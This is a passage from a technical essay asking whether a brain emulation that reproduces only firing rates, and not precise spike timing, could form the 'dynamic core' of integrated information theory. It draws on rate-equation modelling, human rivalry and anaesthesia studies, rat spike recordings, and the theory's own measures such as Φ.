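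Their method starts with the average firing rates of the spiking network. It then calculates how much each neuron's rate would change if one of its inputs fired slightly more often, and uses this as the strength of that connection in the rate network. The method requires the neurons to fire irregularly and mostly independently, so that the total input to each one resembles random noise. Fluctuations in this input must also be small enough that the neuron's response is roughly proportional to them.

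Weak correlations between single neurons can add up to a much stronger correlation between groups, as in the earlier example of two groups of 100 neurons. A brain could therefore meet the condition of weak correlations at the level of neurons and still have a strongly integrated core at the level of groups.

A more serious limit for emulating a whole brain is that the connection strengths in the rate network depend on the average firing rates, so they have to change when the rates do. A network fitted to one state of attention may be wrong for another, and would certainly be wrong for sleep. The dynamic core is supposed to change its membership within a fraction of a second, so an emulation would have to keep recalculating the strengths, which in effect means using nonlinear rate equations.

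The method is also less reliable close to instability. When Grytskyy and colleagues replaced individual neurons with population averages, the result was exact if every neuron had the same number of outgoing connections to each type of neuron. If the number of incoming connections was fixed instead, the result was a good approximation only far from the point where the network became unstable, because disturbances near that point last a long time and produce large fluctuations. The 20 fast units that took 200 milliseconds to become integrated are close to such a point. If the brain integrates slowly in the same way, the linear match may be least accurate in the networks that would have a core.

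Because the method matches only pairs of units, it can also miss relations among three or more, as the Gaussian formulas do.

None of these conditions requires a slow timescale, but the method does exclude states in which many neurons fire almost simultaneously. The visual model that was sensitive to jitter within four milliseconds had synchronous rhythms, so a linear rate network might not reproduce it.

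### How ordinary rate equations miss a fast rhythm

In *Firing rate equations require a spike synchrony mechanism*, Devalle, Roxin and Montbrió (2017) studied a case in which rate equations fail because of synchrony. They simulated 1,000 inhibitory neurons, all connected to one another, with a membrane time constant of 10 milliseconds. Many of the neurons synchronized and produced a gamma rhythm when the effect of each spike at the synapses faded with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, but the rhythm disappeared when that time constant was 50 milliseconds.

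The usual rate equations for such a population are

τ<sub>m</sub> dR/dt = −R + Φ(−Jτ<sub>m</sub>S + Θ),

τ<sub>d</sub> dS/dt = −S + R.

R is the population rate and S the activity of the synapses. The function Φ (unrelated to Tononi's Φ) converts input into a firing rate, J is the strength of inhibition, Θ is the outside input, and τ<sub>m</sub> and τ<sub>d</sub> are the time constants of the neurons and synapses. If the rate rises, the inhibition rises shortly afterwards and brings the rate back down. Devalle and colleagues showed that the rate can overshoot a few times but always settles, whatever the strength of the inhibition, so the equations can't sustain the rhythm that the spiking neurons readily produce.

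Modellers often deal with this by adding a fixed delay before the inhibition takes effect. The population then oscillates with a period of about twice the delay, so a delay of 10 milliseconds gives roughly 50 cycles per second. Grytskyy and colleagues found that rate and spiking networks oscillate under the same conditions when inhibition acts after a delay. But the networks in the 2017 simulations had no delay. Devalle and colleagues found that, for identical neurons, the frequency of the rhythm equals the neurons' own firing rate at one boundary of the oscillating range. A fixed delay would not reproduce a rhythm that speeds up when the neurons fire faster.

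The missing ingredient is the voltage of the neurons between spikes. Devalle and colleagues used a set of equations that are exact for a large population of quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons, a simple type of spiking neuron whose voltage accelerates as it approaches a spike. The equation for S stays the same, and the others become

τ<sub>m</sub> dR/dt = Δ/(πτ<sub>m</sub>) + 2RV,

τ<sub>m</sub> dV/dt = V² − (πτ<sub>m</sub>R)² − Jτ<sub>m</sub>S + Θ.

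V is the average voltage, with zero set so that positive values are above the threshold, and Δ measures how much the neurons differ from one another. If an input pushes V above zero, the term 2RV makes the rate climb steeply as many neurons fire together. The term (πτ<sub>m</sub>R)² represents the reset of each neuron's voltage when it fires, which lowers the average voltage and, as a result, the rate. The voltage then recovers, and the cycle can start again. In simulations, the rate from these equations agreed perfectly with the average rate of 50,000 spiking neurons.

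The extra variable stays inside the group, which affects other neurons only through S. Because S depends on R, groups described by these equations could still exchange only population rates, whereas the units in Darwin VIII also sent one another their phases. Such an emulation would be fully rate-coded, and each of its groups could still synchronize internally.

### What the missing rhythm would do to a core

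The failure that Devalle and colleagues describe concerns populations of inhibitory neurons on their own. Ordinary rate equations with both excitatory and inhibitory populations can oscillate quickly, as in the 40-cycle simulation that Lundervold reports. The purely inhibitory rhythm also requires the neurons to be similar. In the exact equations it disappears once Δ exceeds about 15 per cent of Θ, and in the more realistic simulated neurons the limit was a spread of about 6 per cent in their inputs. If the neurons in a real circuit differ by more than that, there may be no such rhythm for the ordinary equations to fail to reproduce.

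Slow synapses also remove the difficulty if the outside input changes slowly. Devalle and colleagues recovered the ordinary equations under these conditions. When the synapses were slow but the input fluctuated as fast as the membrane time constant, the neurons still synchronized briefly and the ordinary equations failed again. In a brain, the outside input to one group is mostly the output of other groups, so a core whose groups send each other sharp volleys would violate the condition on input even if all its synapses were slow.

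A rate model that leaves out a gamma rhythm could still form a core. A rhythm that repeats every 25 milliseconds almost disappears when activity is averaged over 200 milliseconds, so omitting it would barely change the integration of slow rates unless the rhythm also changed how strongly one group drove another. In that case, the ordinary rate equations could give the reentrant loops the wrong strengths and so put the boundary of the functional cluster in the wrong place.

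Some lasting activity doesn't need a rhythm. *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory* simulates several populations, one of which can switch to a high firing rate after a brief stimulus and stay there while its neurons fire asynchronously. Lowering the background current switches it off. The choice among such states gives a network a repertoire, which differentiation requires. Ordinary rate equations can have similar pairs of stable states. But a population that stays at a constant high rate is again at a fixed point, so its rate doesn't vary until something disturbs it.

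The exact equations have that problem too. They describe a population so large that the random differences between its neurons' spikes average out, so steady input produces either a constant rate or a regular rhythm. Calculating C<sub>N</sub> for a network of such groups would require adding back the fluctuations of finite groups. It would be natural to start with the rule from Grytskyy and colleagues, in which the noise of a group average is proportional to the firing rate and inversely proportional to the number of neurons. But that rule was derived for neurons that fire almost independently, and the spikes in a synchronized volley are not independent.

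A fair test would therefore use a spiking network with reentrant loops and some synchrony, and replace each of its groups with rate equations that include the average voltage and suitable noise. The modeller would fit the equations in one condition, such as one visual stimulus, and then compare the two networks' cluster boundaries and C<sub>N</sub> in conditions not used for the fitting. If ordinary rate equations also reproduced the spiking network's results, the voltage would be unnecessary for a core. If only the equations with voltage did, a core would need synchrony within its groups, but rates would still be enough between them.

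## Recordings from human and animal brains

Simulations can show how precise spike timing affects a network, but not which network a conscious brain resembles. Researchers can investigate this by comparing brain recordings from a person or animal when conscious and when unconscious. Most human recordings come from sensors outside the skull, each of which picks up the combined activity of many neurons. In rats, fine wires in the cortex can detect the spikes of individual neurons. The rat recordings therefore give better evidence about timing, though the human recordings give better evidence about consciousness.

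### Two images that compete for awareness

Edelman and Tononi worked on one of the human experiments, reported in *Increased Synchronization of Neuromagnetic Responses during Conscious Perception* (1999). Srinivasan, Russell and colleagues showed people a red vertical grating through one eye and a blue horizontal grating through the other. In this setup, called binocular rivalry, a person sees only one image at a time, and the two alternate every few seconds. The input to the eyes stays the same, so brain activity that changes with the alternation probably reflects the experience more than the stimulus.

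The two gratings flickered continuously, each at its own frequency. The activity of neurons that respond to a flickering image rises and falls at the frequency of the flicker, so each grating added an oscillation at that frequency to the magnetic field around the head. Srinivasan and colleagues could therefore tell the responses to the two gratings apart, even where the same sensor detected both.

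When a person consciously saw a grating, the signals at its frequency became stronger and more coherent between distant sensors. Coherence measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently two signals keep the same relation at a given frequency. In magnetic recordings of this kind, power at an image's frequency is 50 to 85 per cent lower at many sensors when the person is not conscious of the image. The affected regions extend beyond the visual cortex, but not to the whole brain.

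One would expect this if groups of neurons in distant areas interact more strongly when the image they respond to enters the dynamic core. But coherence can also rise between two areas that both follow the flicker and never exchange a signal. If the response at each sensor has the same power as the background noise at that frequency, a common measure of coherence gives 0.25. If the response becomes four times as powerful at both sensors, the coherence rises to 0.64. Later work on rivalry used partial coherence, which removes the part that comes from each area following the stimulus.

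### Coherent signals without coincident spikes

Even a genuine interaction at the flicker frequency would not show that spikes coincide within milliseconds. If an image flickers eight times a second, each cycle lasts 125 milliseconds. The neurons in two areas could fire at any point in the more active half of the cycle, about 60 milliseconds, with their spikes coinciding no more often than their firing rates predict. The summed signals from the two areas could still be almost perfectly coherent.

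One can estimate how little the flicker signal depends on precise timing. If every spike contributes equally to the signal, jittering the spikes by random times with a standard deviation of σ multiplies the size of a rhythm of frequency f by

exp(−2π²f²σ²).

A jitter of four milliseconds reduces the amplitude of a rhythm of eight cycles per second by 2 per cent, and that of a rhythm of 40 cycles per second by 40 per cent. Timing differences of about four milliseconds changed how neurons responded in the visual model of Lumer and colleagues, but they would be nearly invisible in a signal at eight cycles per second.

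The rivalry experiment is therefore evidence for coordination between population rates that change over tens of milliseconds. A rate-coded emulation that updated every ten milliseconds could reproduce this coordination, but one that averaged over 200 milliseconds would lose the flicker. This is only a weak objection to slow rates, because the experimenters chose the flicker frequency and the core may not normally use it.

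In *Rhythms of Consciousness*, Doesburg, Green and colleagues (2009) found that switches from one image to the other during rivalry were locked in time to bursts of gamma synchrony, which recurred at the theta rate, roughly four to eight times a second. They propose that each burst is a moment of experience, and that the synchronized group of areas dissolves and forms again with every theta cycle. On this proposal, the core would last 125 to 250 milliseconds at a time but depend on gamma rhythms that repeat every 14 to 33 milliseconds. A rate model would have to update every few milliseconds to follow the gamma rhythms.

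Units that exchange fast population rates could have such gamma synchrony, but it doesn't occur only in conscious brains. The review *Perceptual Awareness and Its Relationship with Consciousness* notes that it also accompanies visual processing in unconscious animals, and Sarasso and colleagues note that it can persist or even increase during epileptic seizures. It therefore can't be sufficient for a core, though it may be necessary.

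### Complexity at different timescales

In binocular rivalry, only the content of a conscious person's experience changes, whereas research on sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury compares consciousness with its absence. In the 182 human studies that Sarasso and colleagues reviewed, complexity fell whenever consciousness was lost. It remained high during dreaming and under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can leave an unresponsive person with vivid experiences, so complexity seems to follow experience and not just responsiveness.

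The recordings in these studies differ greatly in speed. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) follows changes in blood oxygen over seconds, while electroencephalography (EEG), recorded with electrodes on the scalp, takes a sample every few milliseconds. Researchers found the difference between conscious and unconscious brains with both methods. If the brains differed only in which spikes coincided within a few milliseconds, the difference should not appear in fMRI, so some slow relations between brain areas must change when consciousness is lost. This favours a coarse reading of the theory, in which the core consists of relations between the average activities of neuronal groups.

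The slow signals may still reflect a fast process. For example, if a loss of spike synchrony weakened the signalling between brain areas, fMRI could show the weakening without showing its cause.

The methods also agree less closely than they seem to. In 102 of the studies, researchers constructed a network from the recorded activity and measured how its parts were separated and connected. In 86, they measured how varied the activity was over time. An fMRI study and an EEG study therefore often differ in how they measure complexity, as well as in their participants and conditions. To isolate the effect of the timescale, researchers would have to change only the timescale.

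### Testing the brain with a pulse

In most of the studies, researchers only observed ongoing activity, so correlations between areas could have come from shared input. In 23 of the studies, they stimulated the cortex directly and recorded how the rest of the brain responded. The perturbational complexity index is one measure based on this approach. Researchers apply a magnetic pulse through the skull, record the response with EEG, keep only the activity that differs significantly from the background, and calculate how hard the resulting pattern is to compress. A response is easy to compress if it stays in one place or if it spreads everywhere in the same form.

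This work also suggests why complexity falls. In deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, cortical neurons tend to go silent shortly after they receive an input. These silent intervals, called OFF-periods, stop the input's effects from spreading through the cortex. Sarasso and colleagues report that OFF-periods also occur in unconscious patients with brain injuries, and that complexity and consciousness both return when the OFF-periods disappear.

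An OFF-period is a drop in the firing rate of a group of neurons, which a rate model can represent, so OFF-periods are some of the best human evidence for the rate view. They suggest that groups fail to form a core because the neurons stop responding, and we need not suppose that their spikes are badly timed. But a silent neuron has neither a useful rate nor any spike times, so OFF-periods remove both signals at once.

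Another possible mechanism may depend more on timing. Large neurons in the fifth layer of the cortex receive feedback from other cortical areas and the thalamus on their upper branches, and input from earlier stages of processing on their lower ones. In rodents, several anaesthetics disconnect the upper branches from the rest of the cell, which would block reentry inside individual neurons. If the upper branches respond best to inputs that arrive together, as the dendrites in Izhikevich and Edelman's model do, the feedback would have to be well timed even in a waking brain.

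### The grain of experience

Sarasso and colleagues also expect problems if complexity is measured at too coarse or too fine a grain. If each unit were a cortical area and each state lasted seconds, the brain would appear to have too few states, so its differentiation would be too low. If each unit were a neuron and each window lasted a few milliseconds, integration would be too low. Synapses sometimes fail to pass on a spike, neural activity is noisy, and signals take time to travel between distant areas, so many real interactions would fall outside the window.

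Sarasso and colleagues suggest using experience as a guide. A moment of experience seems to last tens to hundreds of milliseconds. For the spatial grain, they cite experiments in which electrically stimulating the visual cortex makes people see flashes of light. Activating a piece of cortex about the size of a minicolumn can produce flashes of different colours, but the colour differences disappear when the stimulation covers a larger unit, the hypercolumn. They conclude that minicolumns over hundreds of milliseconds may be a reasonable starting point.

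This is close to the slow group rates that Tononi and Sporns suggested in 2003. However, neither the duration of an experience nor integration time determines timing precision. The evidence about minicolumns is better because it links a physical scale to differences in what people see, but that scale is spatial, not temporal. The evidence is also incomplete, since nobody yet knows whether stimulating single neurons would produce still finer differences or no experience at all.

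### What the scalp does to the measurements

A measure's result can also depend on where one takes it. Trujillo (2026), in *The Relationship Between the Functional Integration and Topological Complexity*, recorded EEG at 72 positions on the scalps of 21 students, who sat quietly for eight minutes and opened or closed their eyes every minute. Trujillo analysed the alpha rhythm, which repeats 7 to 13 times a second, in one-second stretches.

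The study used I(X) for integration. For complexity it used a simpler relative of C<sub>N</sub> called interaction complexity:

C<sub>I</sub>(X) = H(X) − Σ H(x<sub>i</sub> | X − x<sub>i</sub>).

The last term is the uncertainty about each unit that remains once one knows the state of all the others.

Closing the eyes raised integration and lowered complexity. The average change was about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the students' individual changes for integration, and about 0.9 times for complexity. Since all the students were awake, a fall in the complexity of scalp signals doesn't by itself indicate a loss of consciousness.

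In theory, complexity rises to a peak and then falls as integration increases from zero. Trujillo found only the fall at the scalp and used a simulation to find out why. The simulation had 48 sources of electrical activity near the surface at the back of the brain. Trujillo changed their signals step by step from random and independent to rhythmic and nearly identical. Complexity rose and then fell at the sources, as expected, but it mostly fell at the simulated scalp.

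Trujillo attributes the discrepancy mainly to volume conduction, the spread of electrical currents through the tissues of the head. Each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many sources, which smooths out their irregularities. Comparing the complexity of an emulation's internal rates with that of a person's EEG could therefore reveal a mismatch even if the emulation were perfect. A fair comparison would first calculate the EEG that the emulation's activity would produce.

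The study provides little evidence about spike timing. Its filters passed a frequency band only about five cycles per second wide, so the filtered signal contains roughly ten independent values per second, too few to reveal anything that happens within a few milliseconds.

### Spikes in anaesthetized rats

Two groups of researchers calculated integration from the spikes of individual neurons in rats. *Brainstem stimulation augments information integration in the cerebral cortex of desflurane-anesthetized rats* describes an experiment on eight rats, each with 16 fine wires in two neighbouring regions at the back of the cortex, one visual and one that combines information from several senses. The rats breathed the anaesthetic desflurane at 3.5, 4.5 and 6 per cent. At 3.5 per cent they could barely turn themselves upright, and at 4.5 per cent they no longer could, which researchers commonly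 take as a sign that a rat has lost consciousness.

Once a minute for ten minutes, the researchers stimulated a part of the brainstem that helps arouse the cortex. They compared the 14 seconds before each three-second burst of stimulation with the 14 seconds after it, using one-millisecond bins. In the region that combines the senses, integration rose more than fivefold. The average number of distinct spike patterns there rose from 67 to 86, while the average firing rate didn't change.

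Neurons' firing rates can rise and fall together without changing their averages, so unchanged averages are not enough to conclude that the stimulation improved the timing of the spikes and left the rates alone. Suppose two neurons each fire independently at a steady five spikes per second. They will fire in the same millisecond by chance about once every 40 seconds. If both instead alternate in step between half a second at ten spikes per second and half a second of silence, their average rates stay the same, but they coincide about once every 20 seconds, twice as often, without any coordination on the scale of milliseconds.

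That pattern probably doesn't explain the result at 4.5 per cent, where stimulation weakened the slow waves in the cortex. Other shared changes might, such as all the neurons' rates briefly rising and then falling after each burst. The researchers also compared the recorded patterns with shuffled ones, in which they shifted the spikes by random lags while preserving each neuron's average rate. Unless the lags are only a few milliseconds, this shuffling destroys slow shared changes along with fast ones, so it can't separate them.

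Flashes of light similarly raised integration in the visual region after brainstem stimulation, by 90 per cent at the lowest concentration and 114 per cent at the middle one. Flashes alone had no effect. The timing and size of the neurons' average responses to the flashes stayed the same, so the increase must have come from relations between neurons that the averages don't show. Again, these could be precise coincidences or slower variations that the neurons share from one flash to the next.

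These values are also hard to connect with consciousness. Integration did not fall as the concentration rose from 3.5 to 6 per cent, although the rats lost the ability to right themselves within that range. The researchers didn't record the rats awake, so integration may already have fallen at the lowest concentration. Alternatively, neighbouring neurons may remain integrated under anaesthesia while distant areas lose contact with each other. Either way, the experiment shows that arousing the cortex can raise integration at one-millisecond resolution, but not that integration is higher in conscious rats than in unconscious ones.

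### A comparison with waking rats

Eniwaye, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling cortical synaptic effects of anesthesia and their cholinergic reversal*, used rat recordings that included waking data. The rats had 64 electrode contacts in the visual cortex, and each recording lasted 45 to 50 minutes at one of several desflurane concentrations. They analysed the recordings at 0, 2, 4 and 6 per cent. For each calculation they chose 60 neurons at random and divided six-second stretches of their activity into one-millisecond bins.

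Integration tended to fall as the concentration rose, with a correlation of −0.55, though no two concentrations differed significantly. Complexity, which they calculated with the same formula as Trujillo, fell more clearly, with a correlation of −0.73, and was significantly lower at 6 per cent than in waking rats. These results agree with the human studies and with the theory.

However, the neurons also fired less under anaesthesia, and that alone can lower the measured integration. Sixty neurons have 2<sup>60</sup> possible patterns of firing and silence, while six seconds contain only 6,000 one-millisecond bins. With so few samples, a direct calculation underestimates the joint entropy and so overestimates integration. For 60 independent neurons that each fire five times a second, it gives about 0.15 bits on average instead of zero. If the neurons fire half as often, this error falls to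 about 0.05 bits. Some of the measured decline in the rats could come from such a drop in the error.

Less firing can also reduce the true mutual information. The neurons of Pair A fire 20 times a second and share a tenth of their spikes, which gives them a mutual information of 0.0024 nats in one-millisecond bins. If they fired half as often and still shared a tenth of their spikes, it would be 0.0017 nats. A fair comparison between waking and anaesthetized brains would have to equalize the firing rates.

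Another measure, phase coherence, increased with the anaesthetic concentration. It indicates whether one neuron tends to fire at the same point in the interval between another neuron's spikes. When a neuron fires five times a second, that interval lasts about 200 milliseconds, so two neurons can have high phase coherence even if their spikes don't align to within a few milliseconds. Eniwaye and colleagues describe a change from fast, irregular firing in waking rats to slower, more synchronized firing under the anaesthetic. As in seizures, an increase in this loose synchrony accompanied lower complexity.

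The "cholinergic reversal" in the paper's title took place in a simulation. Eniwaye and colleagues built a network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory spiking neurons and adjusted its synapses until its firing rates, phase coherence, integration and complexity resembled those of the rats at each anaesthetic concentration. They then imitated one effect of acetylcholine, a chemical that helps keep the cortex awake, by weakening a potassium current that makes neurons less excitable. Firing rates, integration and complexity rose again, even though the simulated anaesthetic remained in place.

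This predicts how acetylcholine would affect spiking in a real anaesthetized rat. It does little to distinguish between rate and timing explanations, because firing rates and integration recovered together.

### Fast coincidences and slow shared changes

Neither group of researchers compared different bin widths. Both calculated integration only from spikes in the same one-millisecond bin. When one neuron excites another, the second usually fires a few milliseconds later, so the two spikes fall into different bins. Both groups could therefore have missed the effects of many direct connections.

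Eniwaye and colleagues looked for those effects separately. For each pair of neurons, they counted how often one fired within about five milliseconds after the other. They then repeated the count 100 times, each time jittering one neuron's spikes by up to five milliseconds in either direction. If the original data contain more closely spaced spikes than the jittered data, that suggests something faster than slow changes in firing rate.

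The excess due to excitatory connections shrank as the desflurane concentration rose (correlation −0.79), and it was significantly larger in waking rats than at any of the three anaesthetic concentrations. Fast relations between spikes therefore weakened from waking to deep anaesthesia. Lower firing rates may explain part of this weakening, because the score compares the excess with the random variation in the jittered data, and both depend on the number of spikes.

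Even if the whole effect is real, it may not mean that the brain needs precise timing. A working excitatory connection makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire shortly after the sending one, so it produces an excess of spikes at short delays whether or not their timing affects anything else. Desflurane reduces excitation at some synapses and increases inhibition at others. A rate model could represent both changes by altering its connection strengths, and its groups would then influence one another less, as they do in the anaesthetized brain. The excess would be evidence against a rate model only if it had effects that the altered strengths couldn't reproduce.

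### The same spikes in short and long windows

Researchers could analyse the same spikes at several window lengths to find out which timescale distinguishes conscious from unconscious brains. The recordings should cover several distant areas, because the core is supposed to be distributed. Besides waking and deep anaesthesia, they should include dreaming sleep and ketamine, which would help to separate consciousness from movement and responsiveness. However, it is harder to know what a rat experiences in those states than what a person does.

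For each neuron, the researchers would first delete spikes at random from the states with more spikes, until its average rate was the same in every state. They would then calculate integration, complexity and the cluster index in windows of, say, 1, 5, 20, 50 and 200 milliseconds. Measuring integration over 200 milliseconds requires long recordings, but 45 minutes at one concentration would provide 13,500 windows, as long as the animal's state stayed reasonably constant.

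Next, they would jitter the spikes by up to five milliseconds in either direction and repeat every calculation. This moves about half of the spikes out of a five-millisecond window, but only about one in 80 out of a 200-millisecond window. The jitter should therefore barely change the results for long windows, but remove most of what precise timing contributes to the short ones.

| Where conscious and unconscious states differ | Most likely interpretation |
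|---|---|
| In long windows, and in short windows even after jittering | Slow shared changes in firing rates account for the difference |
| Only in short windows, and not after jittering | Spike timing accounts for the difference, and slow rates miss it |
| In long windows, and in short windows only before jittering | Both slow rates and precise timing change with consciousness |

The difference is unlikely to appear only in short windows, since complexity in humans also falls in signals as slow as fMRI. It seems quite possible that the difference appears at both short and long timescales, because Eniwaye and colleagues found that fast relations between spikes also weaken under anaesthesia.

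If so, the analysis would leave open whether precise timing helps produce the slow relations or merely weakens when they do. Jittering a finished recording can't settle that. Researchers would have to disturb the timing in a living brain, perhaps with light, without changing the firing rates, and see whether the slow relations between distant areas survived.

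## Whether matching the rates is enough for a core

Even if future experiments on timing favoured firing rates, a rate-coded emulation with the same integration, cluster index and neural complexity as the waking brain it copied might still have no core. These measures depend on which activities vary together, not on which ones cause which, so a set of recordings can match them as well as a working network can.

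### Playing back a recording

Suppose we record the activity of the earlier network of four reciprocally connected rate units for an hour. We then build four devices with no connections between them, each of which plays back the recording of one unit, and start them together. At every moment each device has the same activity as the unit it copies, so integration, the cluster index and C<sub>N</sub> have the same values as in the original network.

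The same is true of Shanahan's causal density. *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* explains that this measure depends on how well one variable's past predicts another's future. The recordings preserve every such prediction.

The difference appears when we intervene on one unit. If we hold unit 1 in the original network at 1 above its average, its partner's average rises by 0.6 and the averages of the other two units rise by about 0.1. If we do the same in the first device, the other three units keep playing their recordings.

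Matching the measures isn't sufficient for a core in a spiking system either. A million devices could each replay one neuron's recorded spikes at the right moments, preserving every coincidence, without affecting one another. Adding spike times to a rate-coded emulation therefore wouldn't be enough to give it a core.

A functional cluster consists of units that interact, so identical activity alone does not give the playback a core. Sarasso and colleagues list effective and rapid reentrant interactions among the properties that the 1998 hypothesis requires. The four recordings also have a common source, which violates the condition under which I(X) measures interaction. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, call a similar device a trace player. They deny that it carries out the computation it displays, because a computation must also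 hold for inputs and disturbances other than those in the recorded run.

This answer faces an old difficulty, which Kanai and Ma associate with Olympia, a machine that the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined. If nobody interferes, the network and the playback seem to differ only in what would have happened if someone had, and it is hard to see why that should affect experience. One reply is that unit 1's activity a moment ago partly causes unit 2's present activity in the network but not in the playback, and interfering only reveals this difference. The reply works less well for a connection that is carrying no signal. Supporters of integrated information theory accept that even such a connection can matter. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that inactive elements also count in their theory.

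### Two readings of reentry

At each step of a running emulation, the computer calculates every unit's next activity from the current activities of the units connected to it, rather than playing back a recording. A change in one unit therefore spreads to others and comes back. If reentry means ongoing two-way influence, a rate-coded emulation has it.

An obvious worry is that the processor does all the work, updating one unit after another, while the units themselves are only numbers in memory. Kanai and Ma's toy example is helpful here. It has two variables, x and y, each either on or off. At each step x takes the old value of y, and y takes the old value of x, reversed if the input is on. They compare three machines that produce the same outputs as this system:

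- A machine with two registers, or memory cells, overwrites both at every step. Changing the contents of the y register alters what follows, just as changing y does in the original system.
- An unfolded circuit has a new pair of components for each step. No single component plays the part of y throughout, so holding y constant means fixing a whole series of components.
- A lookup table lists the right output for every history of inputs. Unless its own workings keep track of y, only an outside observer could say which part of it stood for y.

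In Kanai and Ma's view, only the register machine has the internal organization of the original. An emulation that stores each unit's rate in memory and overwrites it at every step seems closest to that machine. But a program that saved each step's rates in a new location would be more like the unfolded circuit, and it would be odd if consciousness depended on whether a program reuses its memory. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a persistent component matters for consciousness.

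Their criterion can also distinguish emulations that reproduce only firing rates from those that reproduce individual spikes. It requires every relevant intervention on the brain to have a counterpart in the emulation. A rate-coded emulation has a counterpart for raising the firing rate of a group of neurons, but not for delaying a single neuron's spike by four milliseconds. Which interventions are relevant is supposed to depend on the brain's own organization rather than on an observer's choice.

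One of Kanai and Ma's conditions is that the system's present state, its input and any intervention must together determine its next state. For firing rates to count as the brain's own states, then, two moments with the same rates but different spike times must lead to the same rates afterwards. In the chain of 40 groups, rates averaged over 20 milliseconds fail this test, because a signal with the same rate can either reach the end of the chain or die out at the second group. In the inhibitory network that Devalle and colleagues studied, the population rate fails by itself but passes when combined with the average voltage and synaptic activity. Because real brains are noisy, rates could pass only approximately, and Kanai and Ma worked out their formal definitions only for systems without randomness.

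*Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* gives a reason to expect a coarse description to predict well. The intervals between a single neuron's spikes are irregular, and a system often becomes more predictable when we treat many detailed states as one. This favours population rates if the discarded detail is only noise, but discarding coincident spikes that other neurons respond to makes prediction worse.

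Reentry can also be read more narrowly, as signalling along axons between living populations of neurons. Edelman and Gally's definition does mention excitatory neurons and reciprocal connections. No program has axons, so on this biological reading no emulation has reentry, whether it calculates spikes or rates. The biological reading therefore doesn't support the idea that a core needs precise spikes.

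### The conscious artifact of 2011

Edelman and colleagues call their theory "a strictly biological account" of experience, but they contrast biology with metaphysical proposals, mathematical reduction and "strange physics", not with machines. In the same paper they propose building a conscious artifact, so the phrase gives less support to the biological reading than it seems to.

Their reason is that researchers can trace chains of causes through every level of a simulated brain, but not of a living one. They imagine a robot that explores its surroundings and learns. Its simulated brain would include a dynamic core, a value system modelled on the brain's emotional and motivational signals, and a global workspace, which makes the current contents of consciousness available to many brain functions at once. The main test would be mental imagery, such as rotating an imagined object. They would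 treat success as suggestive of consciousness but not proof of it.

They write of "simulated neurons and synapses" without specifying whether the neurons should send spikes or rates, and focus on how many are needed. The workspace might need millions of neurons and billions of synapses, though earlier work by Jason Fleischer and colleagues on a robot with a modelled hippocampus led them to think far fewer might be enough for imagery. Darwin VIII worked without spikes, but its designers weren't trying to make a conscious robot.

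The proposal makes little sense if reentry requires living axons, so the functional reading fits Edelman's later views better. It leaves open which features of real neurons the simulated ones could lack.

It also suggests a requirement unrelated to spikes. Edelman and colleagues hold that the contents of consciousness get their reference from how brain, body and world work together. A rate-coded emulation with no body, real or simulated, might therefore lack something even if its core were perfect. Dreamers have vivid experiences while largely cut off from their surroundings, but their brains have a history of interacting with the world. An emulation copied from an adult brain would inherit the results of such a history.

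### Measuring effects instead of correlations

Tononi's Φ solves the playback problem by changing what one measures. Instead of watching a system, one interferes with it. Tononi divides a set of elements into two parts, A and B, and replaces the outputs of A with independent random noise, so that A tries out all its possible states equally often. The effective information from A to B is then

EI(A→B) = MI(A<sup>Hmax</sup>; B),

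where A<sup>Hmax</sup> is A with its entropy at the maximum. Since A is now pure noise, B can't be influencing it, and any information they share must come from A's effects on B. The same procedure in the other direction gives EI(B→A), and the two are added together. Tononi then looks for the set's weakest link, which is the division where this sum is smallest in proportion to the largest value the parts would allow. Φ is the sum at that division.

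Suppose two units, each on or off, copy each other at every step. Noise injected into either one passes one bit to the other, so Φ is 2 bits. If one unit starts on and the other off, they swap states forever, and an observer measures one bit of mutual information. If both start on, they stay on, and the observer measures zero. Φ is 2 bits in both cases because it depends on what the units can do to each other. If a recording of the alternating units is played back, the observer still measures one bit, but Φ is zero.

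Φ therefore distinguishes a working network from a recording of it. The drawback is that Φ depends on how the system responds to every possible state, including states that a healthy brain might never enter.

### The grain with the greatest causal power

Tononi's 2004 estimate of the timescale at which Φ peaks was an informed guess. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) shows that a system's causal power can be greater at a coarse scale than at a fine one, which explains how Φ could peak at a coarse scale.

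Three neurons have eight possible patterns of firing and silence. Suppose that a volley, in which all three fire, is always followed by another volley, and that any other pattern is followed by one of the seven non-volley patterns, chosen at random. If we impose each of the eight patterns equally often, the effective information from one step to the next is 0.54 bits. If we distinguish only "volley" from "no volley" and impose each half the time, it is 1 bit. The coarser description, which is a kind of population rate with just two levels, has more causal power because it leaves out random detail.

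*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to the current version of integrated information theory. A unit can combine several neurons, several time steps, or both. A conscious system's own units are those that maximize its integrated information, subject to rules that have awkward consequences for firing rates.

Every unit must have exactly two states. A neuronal group could be a unit that is either above or below a certain rate, but not one with separate states for 5, 20 and 50 spikes per second. Marshall and colleagues argue that additional states would bring in causal power that belongs to the group's parts. In 2004 Tononi had allowed an element to have several firing levels, so the later theory is less compatible with rates on this point.

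A unit's state can also depend on the exact order in which its parts were active. Two neurons have 16 possible firing sequences over two time steps, and there are 65,534 ways to sort these sequences into two nonempty states. Just 30 of these ways depend only on the total number of spikes. The theory gives those 30 no special status in advance, so the best unit might register timing.

Finally, a group counts as one unit only if it is more integrated as a whole than any of its parts. In one of Marshall and colleagues' examples, a weakly connected pair has an integrated information of 0.005, less than the 0.024 of a single element, so the pair is not a unit. A pair with a much stronger connection qualifies. Edelman's neuronal groups fit this criterion because their cells are strongly connected, but a population of independent neurons does not, even though it has an average rate.

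Black-boxing, like averaging, can form a larger unit from smaller parts. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* describes a neuron as a black box whose synapses and other parts are hidden and whose output is either a spike or no spike. If that grain had the most causal power in the brain, the units of consciousness would be spiking neurons, and group rates would be only a convenient summary of their activity.

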